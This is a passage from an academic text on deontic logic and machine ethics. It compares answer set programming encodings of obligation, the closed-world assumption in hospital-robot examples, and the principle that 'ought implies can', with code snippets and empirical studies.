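In the same paper, a robot must rescue a princess by fighting one of two guards. Its chance of surviving is 0.4 against a giant spider and 0.7 against a human ninja. Under a "utilitarian" rule, which requires a survival chance above 0.6, it fights the ninja. When the princess forbids killing humans, no permitted plan is left. She then adds a knight's rule to save her at any cost, and the robot fights the spider and dies. Programmers can easily switch such rules on and off, but the labels can mislead, since this "utilitarian"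 rule considers only the robot's own survival.

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) presents a simplified event calculus in answer set programming (ASP), with a model of causation, and tests it on trolley cases and double effect. In one answer set, somebody pushes a group onto the track, a train hits them, and the crash prevents a second crash further along. The same answer set contains the atom `impermissible(push(group3, main(2)), 0)`, so the program can represent the push as both happening and impermissible. The researchers' later paper, *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, extends the approach to several ethical theories.

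Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, do define obligation. Their framework has a program of beliefs, a set of goals that must be true, some assumptions the agent can make, and a ranking of the resulting models. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the best models that satisfy the goals. Since goals are strict, a duty that people can break becomes a choice between doing it and incurring a sanction. Chisholm's story about the man who ought to help his neighbours has three goals:

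- He goes, or sanction 1 applies.
- If he goes, he tells them, or sanction 2 applies.
- If he does not go, he does not tell them, or sanction 3 applies.

Models with fewer sanctions are better, so in the best model he goes and tells them. For the case where he doesn't go, Kowalski and Satoh remove "he goes" from the available assumptions. The best model then contains only sanction 1, and in it he neither goes nor tells them. It follows that he ought not to tell them, which matches the story, but also that he ought not to go.

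The sanction still shows that a wrong was done, even though the obligation has reversed. In the same way, once Smith has been robbed, it follows that he ought to have been robbed. Kowalski and Satoh call this "undoubtedly unintuitive", but reply that an agent's task is to satisfy its goals, and nobody has to bring about a robbery that has already happened. This answers the worry about what an agent should do, but it also means that their obligation operator O is a poor guide to what anyone did wrong.

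### Obligation as a constraint

In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gopal Gupta and colleagues turn each norm into a constraint.

| Norm | Code | Answer sets it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Op | `:- not p.` | those without p |
| Fp | `:- not -p.` | those without -p |
| Pp | `:- -p.` | those with -p |
| q → Op | `:- q, not p.` | those with q but without p |
| O(q → p) | `:- q, not p.` | those with q but without p |

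In this approach, answer sets represent acceptable worlds. The paper presents the encoding as a solution to Jørgensen's dilemma, because a constraint limits the acceptable worlds but is not itself true or false.

Ross's paradox of the letter causes no problem here. The constraint `:- not mail.` rejects every answer set in which nobody mails the letter. Adding the derived duty to mail or burn it, as `:- not mail, not burn.`, rejects no others. Gupta and colleagues explain the paradox differently. They represent the problematic step as the rule `burn :- mail` and object that it has no basis in fact. But that rule means that mailing a letter burns it, which Ross's inference does not imply.

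Chisholm's story is harder to encode, because the plain constraint `:- not go.` leaves it with no answer set. The constraint requires `go`, but the fact that the man stays at home excludes it. The paper therefore writes the duty to go as a rule that other information can block.

| Sentence | Code |
|---|---|
| He ought to go. | `-go :- not go, not -go.` |
| If he goes, he ought to tell them. | `:- go, not tell.` |
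| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. | `:- -go, not -tell.` |
| He doesn't go. | `-go.` |

The program may also assume either `tell` or `-tell`. The rule in the top row excludes any answer set that contains neither `go` nor `-go`. In such a set, both conditions of the rule would hold, so it would add `-go`. But then `not -go` would fail, and nothing would support `-go`. If `-go` is already a fact, however, the rule has no effect. The constraint on staying at home then requires `-tell`, so the only answer set is {-go, -tell}. The contradiction no longer arises, and the man doesn't tell his neighbours that he is coming.

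### What remains of the broken duty

Deleting the duty to go from this program leaves the answer set {-go, -tell} unchanged, so the output is the same whether the man broke a duty to visit his neighbours or never had one.

The duty to go may make no difference even before he breaks it. If he has not yet decided, we remove the fact `-go` and let the program assume either `go` or `-go`. The program then has two answer sets, {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}, and does not rank one above the other. The rule rejects only answer sets that leave open whether he goes. Encoding the opposite duty, to stay at home, in the same way gives `go :- not -go, not go.`, which rejects exactly the same sets. The duty to go makes a difference only if the program cannot assume `-go` and we have to supply it as a fact.

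This is alarming in the gentle murder case, where the encoding accepts both {-kill} and {kill, kill_gently}, so a planner that can choose either may commit the murder if it does so gently.

The paper also has a version of Chisholm's program that names the exception. Staying at home puts the atom `ignore_obligation` in the answer set, where it could serve as a record of the breach. However, the paper uses the same device for genuine exceptions, such as being allowed to eat asparagus with one's fingers. In a longer example about a borrowed car, the atom `fail_to_return_by_noon` holds when the borrower has fallen ill, which most people would consider an excuse. If he keeps the car without a reason that the programmer listed, the program has no answer set. The lack of an answer set shows that something is wrong, but not which duty he broke or what he should do next.

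### Conditions and permissions

The same constraint encodes both O(q → p) and q → Op. Gupta and colleagues explain that the two formulas differ in whether one checks the condition q in the present world or in the acceptable ones. The constraint checks q and p in the same answer set, so it cannot express this difference.

As Chisholm's conditionals showed, SDL derives a duty to do p from the fact q only if the norm is written as q → Op, not as O(q → p). An ASP constraint about helping a patient who falls requires help once she has fallen, whichever form the programmer meant. This is usually what people want, and Kowalski and Satoh count it as an advantage that programmers need not choose between the forms. But because the encoding drops the distinction, it replaces SDL's conditionals rather than translating them.

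The treatment of permission is a more serious problem. The hospital's rule that the robot may enter if the patient has called becomes `:- called, -enter.`, which rejects every plan in which the patient has called and the robot definitely stays out. The paper points out that a permission to do p leaves two possible answer sets, one with p and one with neither p nor -p. But a robot at a patient's door eventually has to enter or stay out, and if the program must settle every action one way or the other, permission to enter has the same effect as an obligation.

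A constraint examines each answer set separately, so it cannot express SDL's weaker requirement that p hold in at least one of them.

### Obligation as a predicate

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) keeps O and F as predicates in the answer sets. It writes norms as soft constraints, marked `:~`, which penalize an answer set that violates them instead of rejecting it. The solver returns the answer sets with the lowest penalties, minimizing the more important penalties first.

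All their programs share eleven rules, which they call the common core. For each action the programmer lists, the core guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent does it. Strict rules leave four combinations:

| Obligatory? | Forbidden? | Does the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |
| no | no | no |

Two soft constraints then add a minor penalty for every obligation and prohibition, so that none appears without a norm behind it.

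For Ross's letter, the programmer lists the actions `mail` and `burn` and adds `:~ -O(mail).`, which imposes a major penalty if mailing is not obligatory. Each action has four possible combinations, so there are sixteen in total. The major penalty eliminates the twelve in which mailing is not obligatory. Of the other four, the minor penalties eliminate the one that makes burning obligatory and the one that forbids it. The agent mails the letter in both remaining answer sets, and also burns it in one of them. Adding a strict constraint that nobody can do both leaves only the answer set in which the agent mails the letter without burning it.

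O applies only to the names of listed actions, so "mail or burn" never becomes obligatory. The inheritance rule cannot be applied, which means its useful conclusions are lost too. For example, a ban on entering a room does not yield the atom `F(enter_with_music)`, although the ban does prevent the agent from entering with music if the programmer adds that this is a way of entering. Duties that do not correspond to particular actions are more awkward, such as the duty Hatschka and colleagues mention to see to it that a child stays dry, which may require keeping the child indoors when it is about to rain.

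The fence regulations test whether a program can tell a breach from an exception. An inland cottage must have no fence, any fence there must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The full code is in Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*. One soft constraint adds a penalty of 1 if having a fence is not forbidden, and another adds 1 if there is a fence but no obligation for it to be white. Neither applies by the sea. Running the program on four cottages gives these results:

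| Cottage | Is a fence forbidden? | Must it be white? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | yes | no | 0 |
| Inland, white fence | no | yes | 1 |
| Inland, black fence | no | no | 2 |
| By the sea, black fence | no | no | 0 |

The seaside owner may choose any colour, and an inland owner who has put up a fence must have a white one. But once the inland fence exists, the program no longer forbids it. The program derives the same deontic atoms for a black fence inland as for one by the sea, although the inland fence breaks two regulations and the seaside fence breaks none. Only the penalty differs, and in a larger code the total penalty would not show which norms somebody had broken.

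Chisholm's story has the same outcome. When the man stays at home, the answer set correctly contains `F(tell)`, but it also contains `-O(assist)`, meaning that he has no duty to help. This happens because the core never allows an obligation without the matching deed, a principle (Op → p) that SDL omits. Hatschka accepts it because O in these programs marks the best way to act in the circumstances. A planner can use that notion, but a court cannot, because it must be able to recognize obligations that people have violated.

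Predicates do not require this principle. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, attach deontic operators only to atoms and show how to reduce the resulting theories to ASP. As Cabalar (2022), in *Deontic ASP*, explains, p, Op and Fp are then three separate atoms, and Op and Fp can sometimes hold together. Explicit permission is the strong negation of Fp, so it requires nobody to do anything. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, provide a working system with these operators. Chisholm's story can be written in this style in ordinary ASP:

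```
o_go.
o_tell :- go.
f_tell :- -go.
-go.
violated :- o_go, -go.
```

The only answer set is {o_go, -go, f_tell, violated}. The man still ought to go, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, and he has broken a duty. But the program uses only factual detachment, so before anyone knows whether he will go, it derives no duty to tell them. Adding `o_tell :- o_go` for deontic detachment would bring back the conflict over telling them.

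### Filters and facts

A norm written as a constraint rules out plans that violate it. This suits the view that norms are commands, since a constraint has no truth value and appears in no answer set. For the same reason, it cannot serve as a premise. One of Gupta and colleagues' examples is the rule that if you are required to wear a hazmat suit and the alarm goes off, you must evacuate. Their translation replaces "you are required to wear a suit" with "you wear a suit". If the program lets a violation cancel the duty to wear a suit, a worker who has failed to put his on no longer has to evacuate.

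A norm written as a predicate is a fact in the program, like the fact that medicine is due. Other rules can refer to it, and the program can compare it with what somebody did. ASP does not determine whether `o_go` reports a moral truth or an entry in a code of conduct, so moral realists and anti-realists can both use it. An error theorist can also accept the common core, though not SDL, because the core derives no obligations until somebody adds a norm.

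But `o_go` is only a name until other rules connect it to action. The common core does this with strict rules, such as `:- F(X), Do(X).`, which rejects any answer set where the agent does something forbidden. Because these rules filter out violations, the core cannot describe a breach. If they added a minor penalty instead, the program for Chisholm's story would keep `O(assist)` after the man stayed at home, and would still rank plans in which he goes above the others whenever going is possible.

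## Treating what cannot be proved as false

In a logic program, `not wait` holds whenever the program cannot derive `wait`, so nobody needs to supply evidence that the robot is not waiting. People reason this way too. A traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline's timetable concludes that there isn't one.

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) named the assumption behind this inference. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple positive statement counts as false if it does not follow from the stored information. Reiter's example is a table of four teachers, a to d, which lists only a and b as teaching a certain student. The natural answer to "who does not teach her?" is c and d. Ordinary logic returns no names, because the table doesn't rule out that c and d teach her. The closed-world assumption gives the natural answer, but using it means assuming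 that there are "no gaps in our knowledge".

The assumption can produce a contradiction when information is missing. Suppose a patient developed a rash after taking two new drugs, so her record contains "allergic to the first drug or to the second". Neither allergy can be proved on its own, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter shows that a consistent database stays consistent under the assumption if none of its statements contains alternatives of this kind.

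*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a corresponding procedure that infers not-P when every possible proof of P fails. Clark justified it by treating the rules for a predicate as its complete definition. In the rule "a patient is allergic to a drug if she has reacted to it", "if" then becomes "if and only if", which implies that nobody is allergic to a drug they have never taken.

### A blank allergy record

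Suppose a hospital robot gives a drug if a doctor has prescribed it and the patient is not known to be allergic:

```
prescribed.
give :- prescribed, not allergic.
```

The patient's allergy record is blank. The program cannot derive `allergic`, so `not allergic` holds and the only answer set is {prescribed, give}. If a nurse adds the fact `allergic.`, the rule no longer applies and the robot withholds the drug.

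Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added strong negation because the older programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. `-allergic` holds only if the program derives that the patient is not allergic. A program can then answer a question with "yes", "no" or "unknown", as Lierler (2024) explains in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*. The cautious version of the robot's rule is `give :- prescribed, -allergic.`

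| Allergy record | Rule with `not allergic` | Rule with `-allergic` |
|---|---|---|
| allergic | withholds | withholds |
| not allergic | gives | gives |
| blank | gives | withholds |

Gelfond and Lifschitz also showed how to write the closed-world assumption as a rule, which here is `-allergic :- not allergic.` If the programmer adds it to the cautious version, the robot goes back to giving the drug. The rule means that patients without a recorded allergy have none, and a nurse could say whether that is true at a particular hospital.

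Which version does less harm depends on the drug. Let a be the proportion of patients with blank records who are allergic, H the harm of giving the drug to a patient who is allergic, and W the harm of withholding it from a patient who is not. The average harm is aH if the robot gives the drug and (1 − a)W if it withholds it. If a is 2 percent, withholding is better only when a reaction is more than 49 times as bad as a missed dose. That may be true of a mild painkiller, but probably not of an antibiotic that a patient with sepsis needs at once. Neither program contains these quantities, so each applies the same rule to both drugs.

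Whether default negation leads the robot to give or withhold a drug also depends on the choice of predicate. If the hospital had recorded which drugs each patient tolerates, the rule `withhold :- prescribed, not tolerates.` would make the robot withhold the drug when the record was blank.

### Facts and norms

A machine can apply the closed-world assumption to facts, so that no recorded harm means no harm, or to norms, so that no recorded prohibition means permission. These uses need different justifications. A patient may have an allergy that is missing from her record, but a hospital's code may consist of exactly the rules that the hospital has written down. If the machine's program contains all of those rules and none forbids photographing sleeping patients, the machine can correctly conclude that the code does not forbid it, but not that it is morally acceptable.

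Missing facts can also make a prohibition disappear. Suppose the engineer writes the allergy rule as a norm:

```
prescribed.
f_give :- allergic.
give :- prescribed, not f_give.
```

The code is complete here, since it forbids giving the drug to an allergic patient. But when the patient's record is blank, the program cannot derive `f_give`, so the robot gives the drug even if the patient is allergic.

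### Weak and strong permission

Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre (2022), in *A Preliminary Study on Deontic Answer Set Programming*, illustrate weak permission (no norm forbids the act) and strong permission (a norm expressly allows it) with two rules for parking:

```
park :- not -can_park.
park :- can_park.
```

A driver who follows the first rule parks unless she has evidence of a ban, while one who follows the second parks only if she has evidence of permission.

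People sometimes argue that no code can have gaps, because whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that this principle is ambiguous. As before, let N(Fp) mean that the code forbids p, and let N(Pp) mean that it permits p.

- With weak permission, the principle is ¬N(Fp) → ¬N(Fp). If no norm forbids an act, no norm forbids it. This is true of every code, including an empty one, but it is trivial and fills no gaps.
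- With strong permission, the principle is ¬N(Fp) → N(Pp). If no norm forbids an act, some norm permits it. This is a substantive claim, and it is false of any code with a gap, such as the hospital's rules for entering patients' rooms.

The argument against gaps needs the second reading to be true, but only the first is certain. Lawmakers can make the second reading true by adding a norm that permits everything the code does not forbid. They have a good reason to do so in criminal law, since people should be able to know in advance what they could be punished for. It is much less clear that this reason applies to a robot that gives injections.

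### Closures that are easy to miss

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for double effect, once corrected, contains both kinds of closure, because two of its conditions require only that the prover fail to find a prohibition or a bad intention. The test also requires a proof of net benefit, but that proof counts only the effects the engineers included, so a harm they overlooked counts as zero.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* closes the norms differently. When "p is permitted" is a condition of a rule, Gupta and colleagues translate it as `not -p`, which holds if the program has no information about p.

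The event calculus has a similar default, the law of inertia, which keeps every condition as it was unless a recorded event changes it. In simplified form, for a condition F and a time T:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not ended(F,T).
```

Without this default, programmers would have to specify everything each event leaves unchanged, for example that giving a patient a tablet does not move her bed. But suppose a patient needs one dose at eight o'clock, and a nurse gives it and forgets to record it. At nine, the program still derives that the patient needs a dose, and the robot gives her a second one.

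Programmers may not write down the closed-world assumption. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* that it is "already implicit" in the procedure that runs their programs.

The law of inertia also makes proofs less of a guarantee than they seemed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that provability in their calculus is non-monotonic because it includes the event calculus, so a new premise can invalidate an existing proof. Even a robot that acts only when it can prove an act permissible may therefore be assuming that nothing has happened without its knowledge.

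### The case for defaults

No hospital could record every negative fact. With 300 patients and 1,000 drugs, it would need 300,000 entries on allergies alone, nearly all of them negative. Negation by failure makes the negative entries unnecessary and also shortens rules. Kowalski, who studied legislation written as logic programs, observes that a definition then needs to state only the conditions under which something holds.

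Schlipf (1992), in *Formalizing a logic for logic programming*, grants that negation as failure "clearly is not logically sound" but stresses how often people use it. If company records do not show that Mr. Jones was ever a vice president, managers infer that he never was. A robot that did not reason this way would be of little use, since it could hardly ever prove that delivering a tablet would harm nobody. Requiring proof does not make the robot safe, because failing to act can also cause harm.

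Defaults can also be corrected. Once a nurse records the allergy, the program no longer derives `give`. This is a good defence of a default about which room to clean first, but a weaker defence of one about injections, because the robot cannot take back a drug it has already injected.

*Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of notes on Kowalski's work, quotes his view that negation as failure is justified if we believe we have "all the positive information that there is to be had". The managers can reasonably believe this about vice presidents, because the company appoints them. The robot has no such reason to believe it about allergies, especially if nobody has asked the patient.

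### Asking before assuming

One remedy is to give the robot a third option. The rules in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014) tell someone at a railway crossing to cross if there is evidence that no train is coming, wait if there is evidence that one is, and listen if there is neither. The medication robot can use the same pattern:

```
give :- prescribed, -allergic.
withhold :- prescribed, allergic.
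ask :- prescribed, not allergic, not -allergic.
```

The robot asks the patient about allergies if her record is blank. If she mentions none, it becomes more reasonable to assume that she has none. The programmer can add this assumption as a restricted closure, `-allergic :- asked, not allergic.` *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* has a similar rule, in which a bus driver may conclude from a lack of evidence that no train is coming, but only if he is wearing his glasses.

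An unconscious patient cannot answer, so the programmer still has to choose a default, perhaps giving the drug if a delay could kill the patient and calling a doctor otherwise.

### Deontic equilibrium logic

Cabalar and colleagues developed deontic equilibrium logic, which extends these choices to norms. It builds on equilibrium logic, which explains answer sets by comparing what a reasoner assumes with what she can prove. Let T be the set of assumed statements and H the set of proved ones. Then `not p` holds if p is not in T. T is an equilibrium model if the rules hold when H equals T but fail when H is any proper subset of T.

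In the first medication program, {prescribed, give} is an equilibrium model, but {prescribed, allergic} is not. If T contains `allergic`, the rule for giving the drug does not apply, so an H containing only `prescribed` satisfies the program. Nothing supports the assumption of an allergy, and by the closed-world assumption again, its absence needs no support.

In the deontic version, either kind of negation can precede Op and Fp, so `not Fp` expresses weak permission and ¬Fp strong permission. This allows two opposite closures over norms:

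- ¬Fp ← not Fp: whatever is not forbidden is permitted.
- Fp ← not ¬Fp: whatever is not permitted is forbidden.

An engineer can choose a different closure for each kind of act, for example the first for talking to patients and the second for giving them drugs. If she applies both to an act that the code does not mention, the program has two answer sets, one that permits the act and one that forbids it.

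Cabalar and colleagues use the second closure for the cottage regulations, with an explicit permission for fences by the sea. An inland fence then remains forbidden after the owner has built it, unlike in Hatschka's program. If the location is not given, the program forbids the fence, so a seaside owner has to show where the cottage is.

Default negation also helps with Chisholm's story. In this logic, the conditional duty to tell the neighbours becomes two rules. The man ought to tell them if he goes, and also if he ought to go and there is no evidence that he won't. Before anyone knows what he will do, the second rule yields a duty to tell them. Once the program contains the fact that he is staying at home, that rule no longer applies, and he has a duty not to tell them instead. He still has a duty to go, so the program can identify the breach.

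The second rule presumes that people will do their duty until there is evidence that they won't. That is a fair way to work out what the man should do, but a robot deciding whether the neighbours need another helper should not rely on it.

The logic weakens the no-conflict axiom in a similar way. Op and Fp cannot hold together unless the program contains p or ¬p. If a robot must both enter a room and stay out, the program has no answer set until the robot has done one or the other. The program can then be used to record which norm the robot broke, but not to guide its choice beforehand.

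Cabalar and Moar's software can explain a statement it derives by listing the rules behind it, which is useful for strong permissions because they need a rule. A weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition, so an overseer checking one has to look for rules missing from the code. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines the logic with a logic of time.

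### Who has to prove what

Letting a program treat unforbidden acts as morally permitted assumes that its moral code prohibits every wrong act and that the program can establish when each prohibition applies. Letting it treat acts as forbidden unless the code permits them assumes that the code covers every acceptable act. Both are strong assumptions about a list of rules that people have written, and moral particularists would reject them.

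The closures also place the burden of proof on different people. If everything not forbidden is permitted, a patient who objects to a new practice has to find a norm against it. If everything not permitted is forbidden, the hospital has to find a norm that allows it. Societies use both. Citizens may generally do what the criminal law does not forbid, while companies usually need approval before they can sell a new medicine.

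Answer set programming does not require either closure, and `not Fp` is not by itself a moral claim, so even an error theorist can accept it for every act. But the rule ¬Fp ← not Fp, read as a rule about morality, would commit her to moral permissions, as SDL's definition of P did. The programmer makes the moral assumption by adding that rule, or by letting the robot act whenever `not Fp` holds.

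## Ought implies can as an axiom

A robot with a flat battery cannot deliver a parcel, and most people would probably say it has no duty to. The principle that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do is called "ought implies can". Philosophers usually associate it with Kant, although a Roman legal maxim already held that there is no obligation to do the impossible. The principle is a theorem of some deontic logics, so anyone who uses one of them accepts it, in whatever sense that logic gives to "can".

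### Two derivations

Standard deontic logic (SDL) proves only a weak version, that no contradiction is obligatory:

1. O(p ∨ ¬p). This follows by necessitation, because p ∨ ¬p is a theorem.
2. O(p ∨ ¬p) → ¬O¬(p ∨ ¬p). This is an instance of the no-conflict axiom.
3. ¬O¬(p ∨ ¬p). This follows from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens.

Since ¬(p ∨ ¬p) is a contradiction and every contradiction implies every other, the inheritance rule extends the result to all contradictions. But SDL still allows a robot to have a duty to be on two floors at once, because this is physically impossible without being a contradiction, and SDL has no operator for possibility that could rule it out.

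In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity. Let □p mean "necessarily p" and ◇p mean "possibly p", which is short for ¬□¬p. In Kanger's version, d stands for "all normative demands are met", and Op is defined as □(d → p), so p is obligatory if meeting all demands necessitates p. The logic has axiom K and necessitation for □, and one further axiom, ◇d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Op → ◇p among its theorems. The proof is short:

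1. □(d → p). Assume Op, which means this by definition.
2. □¬p. Suppose, for contradiction, that p is impossible.
3. □¬d. This follows from lines 1 and 2, because d → p and ¬p together imply ¬d.
4. ¬□¬d. This is the axiom ◇d, and it contradicts line 3. So p is possible.

Since □(d → d) is a theorem, so is Od, and applying "ought implies can" to Od gives the axiom ◇d. The axiom and the principle are therefore equivalent under Kanger's definition, so deriving the principle from the axiom gives it no independent support.

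The definition also extends each obligation to its necessary consequences. If mailing a letter necessarily uses up a stamp, a duty to mail it implies a duty to use a stamp, an inference that is not valid in SDL. The formula □p → Op is also a theorem, so whatever nobody can prevent is obligatory.

Anderson used a constant s, roughly "there is a liability to sanction", and defined Op as □(¬p → s). This looks more like an explanation of obligation than Kanger's definition, which refers to demands. But people can have duties that nobody would punish them for breaking, and "liability" may itself mean that punishment is permissible. The proofs work under either reading.

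### What "can" means

The reduction does not specify what kind of necessity □ expresses. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) compares ten versions of the principle in an agency logic related to Horty's. In this logic, □p means that p is settled whatever anyone now chooses, and [i]p means that agent i's choice guarantees p. The table applies four of the versions to a robot that has to bring a parcel to a third-floor flat.

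| Sense of "can" | Principle | A case that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Op → ¬O¬p | The robot must deliver the parcel and must also not deliver it. |
| Actually possible | Op → ◇p | The building has burned down. |
| Within the agent's power | Op → ◇[i]p | Somebody else has to open the front door. |
| Within the agent's control | Op → (◇[i]p & ◇[i]¬p) | A neighbour may deliver the parcel if the robot doesn't. |

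Anyone who accepts the third principle must also accept the first two. Horty's logic contains the third principle, so Bringsjord and colleagues' hospital robots could not have a duty to do something they were unable to do. This condition is strict, because a robot has a duty to deliver a parcel only if it can guarantee delivery whatever other people do. If anyone could block the lift, the robot has no duty to deliver the parcel, though it may have a duty to set off. A designer who uses such a logic should therefore define the robot's duties in terms of its own actions.

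None of the formulas requires the agent to know what to do. If the front door has a four-digit keypad, one of the 10,000 codes will open it, so by their standard the robot can enter even if it doesn't know which one. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* describes an analysis by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, who suggests that "can" may also require know-how. That requirement would release the robot from a duty to enter, but perhaps not from a duty to ask for the code.

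Five of the ten versions also require that the obligation could go unfulfilled, or that the agent could leave it unfulfilled. These versions conflict with necessitation, which makes tautologies obligatory. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore define a second kind of obligation, Op & ◇¬p, which meets the requirement by definition. They concede that this solution may look ad hoc. A much less demanding version is Op → O◇p, by which whatever is obligatory ought to be possible. It holds even in their weakest logic, since an obligatory p is true in every ideal world and whatever is true is possible. Even someone who believes in impossible duties could accept it.

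### Whether inability cancels a duty

Peter Vranas defends a version of the principle that requires both ability and opportunity. A good swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim but not the opportunity. He argues that obligations are reasons for action, that there are reasons only for actions the agent could potentially perform, and that a potential action requires ability and opportunity. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) discusses another argument for the principle, that it explains why nobody can rationally deliberate about doing the impossible.

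Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects to the axiom with cases in which people make themselves unable to do their duty. Suppose Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch and then deliberately stays at home until it is too late. If inability cancels the duty, Adams can get out of a promise by making it impossible to keep. Sinnott-Armstrong told The Duke Chronicle, in *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016), that many people find duties that people cannot fulfil unfair, "but I think that's the way morality is". He accepts that "you ought to" usually suggests "you can", but he thinks this is a conversational suggestion that a speaker can cancel.

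*A Puzzle Surrounding Kant's Law* (McNamara, 2010) gives the similar case of a man who owes $10 tonight and has just gambled away the last of his money. "I'm obliged to pay you, but I can't" sounds sad, not contradictory. A defender of the principle can reply that the man did wrong by gambling while he still had the money to pay, and that he now has other duties, such as apologising and paying later. On this account, dropping the duty to pay tonight loses nothing, provided that something keeps track of the earlier wrong.

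Richmond Thomason's distinction between deliberating and judging, which McNamara reports, explains why both sides sound right. When we deliberate, we consider only the options still open. When we judge someone, we may compare what happened with options that were open earlier, and "ought" then need not imply "can". Kürthy, Del Prete and Barlassina argue in *“Must” implies “can”* that "must", rather than "ought", implies "can". Their view would suit logics that read O as a strict requirement.

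The argument from regret starts with someone who has promised to visit two friends and can visit only one. She keeps one promise and regrets breaking the other, which seems to show that she had both duties. Since each visit was possible on its own, this contradicts "ought implies can" only if her two duties combine into a duty to make both visits, as they do in SDL. Bernard Williams therefore kept the principle and rejected the combination. Regret is also weak evidence of a broken duty, since a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible.

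### What people judge

Experiments can show whether "ought" implies "can" in ordinary speech, which matters if a logic is supposed to capture what moral words mean. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments with about 40 people in each condition. In one story, Walter promises to pick Brown up from the airport but has a serious car accident. Participants chose among four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able", and 80 percent chose "obligated, but not physically able". In another story, a man paralysed from birth sees a girl drowning, and 95 percent chose the corresponding answer. People hardly ever blamed those who were physically unable to act, so Buckwalter and Turri suggest that blame implies "can" although "ought" does not.

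Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, reply that participants were summarising the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then loses the ability. They repeated the airport experiment with different wordings:

| Wording | Chose the answer with obligation and inability |
|---|---|
| Obligated, but not able | 88% |
| Not able, but obligated | 47.5% |
| Obligated, even if not able | 5% |

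In a second study they asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 said no. The words "even if" and "because" do not seem to have pushed many people towards the principle, since in a similar story 84 percent denied the obligation without them and 88 percent with them. The reply is weaker for the man paralysed from birth, who never had the ability. Kurthy and colleagues tested only the version in which the paralysis is sudden, and 73 percent denied that he was obligated.

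Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, varied the reason a person could not keep a promise. Adams has promised to meet Brown at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and in the other he decides not to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated their agreement, from −50 to 50, with the statement that at 11:45 "it is still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon". In the breakdown version 68 percent disagreed, while 60 percent agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. A further experiment found that "ought" judgments correlated with judgments of blame but not with judgments of ability.

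Cohen defends the principle in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, partly by citing a follow-up study by Michael Hannon. Seventy percent of Hannon's participants agreed with the statement about the Adams who stayed at home. When asked what they meant, 58 percent of those who agreed chose the answer that he ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. So at most 29 percent of all participants thought he still had a duty to do what had become impossible. Cohen adds that people who want to blame Adams may look for a duty he could have fulfilled.

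The results suggest that most people think an accident cancels a promise, but are more divided when someone causes his own inability to keep it. The axiom Op → ◇p cannot express this difference because it refers only to whether p is possible, not to why it became impossible.

### A robot that drains its battery

Suppose a robot has to deliver medicine by six o'clock. At four it has just enough charge for the trip, but it spends an hour driving round a car park, and by five the battery is flat. If □ means "settled now", the Anderson-Kanger reduction implies that the robot no longer has a duty to deliver the medicine. The reduction also makes whatever is settled obligatory, so the robot now ought not to deliver it. A monitor that checks current duties at six will find no breach, so a planner that minimises such breaches need not avoid the car park.

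One repair is to date each duty. O₄p means that at four o'clock it is obligatory that the medicine arrive by six, and O₅p means that this is still obligatory at five. O₄p is true and O₅p is false, which fits "ought implies can" at both times. The monitor compares every dated duty with what happened and reports a breach of O₄p. But it also reports a breach if the customer cancels the order at five, unless the designer has added an exception for cancellations.

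A prior duty to stay able identifies the wrong more precisely. The hospital could forbid the robot to waste charge it needs for a delivery. The reduction can also yield such a duty. If the medicine can arrive only if the robot still has charge at five, the duty to deliver implies a duty to have charge at five. The robot breaks this duty while it can still keep it. But if a passer-by might swap the battery, charge at five is no longer strictly necessary, so the derived duty disappears and the robot may gamble on a stranger's help. The hospital's rule still applies, but a robot that wastes the charge breaks it even if a stranger swaps the battery and the medicine arrives on time.

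The remaining repair keeps the duty after it becomes impossible and records the breach:

```
duty(deliver) :- accepted, not cancelled.
todo(deliver) :- duty(deliver), not impossible(deliver).
breach(deliver) :- duty(deliver), six_oclock, not delivered.
blame(deliver) :- breach(deliver), wasted_charge.
```

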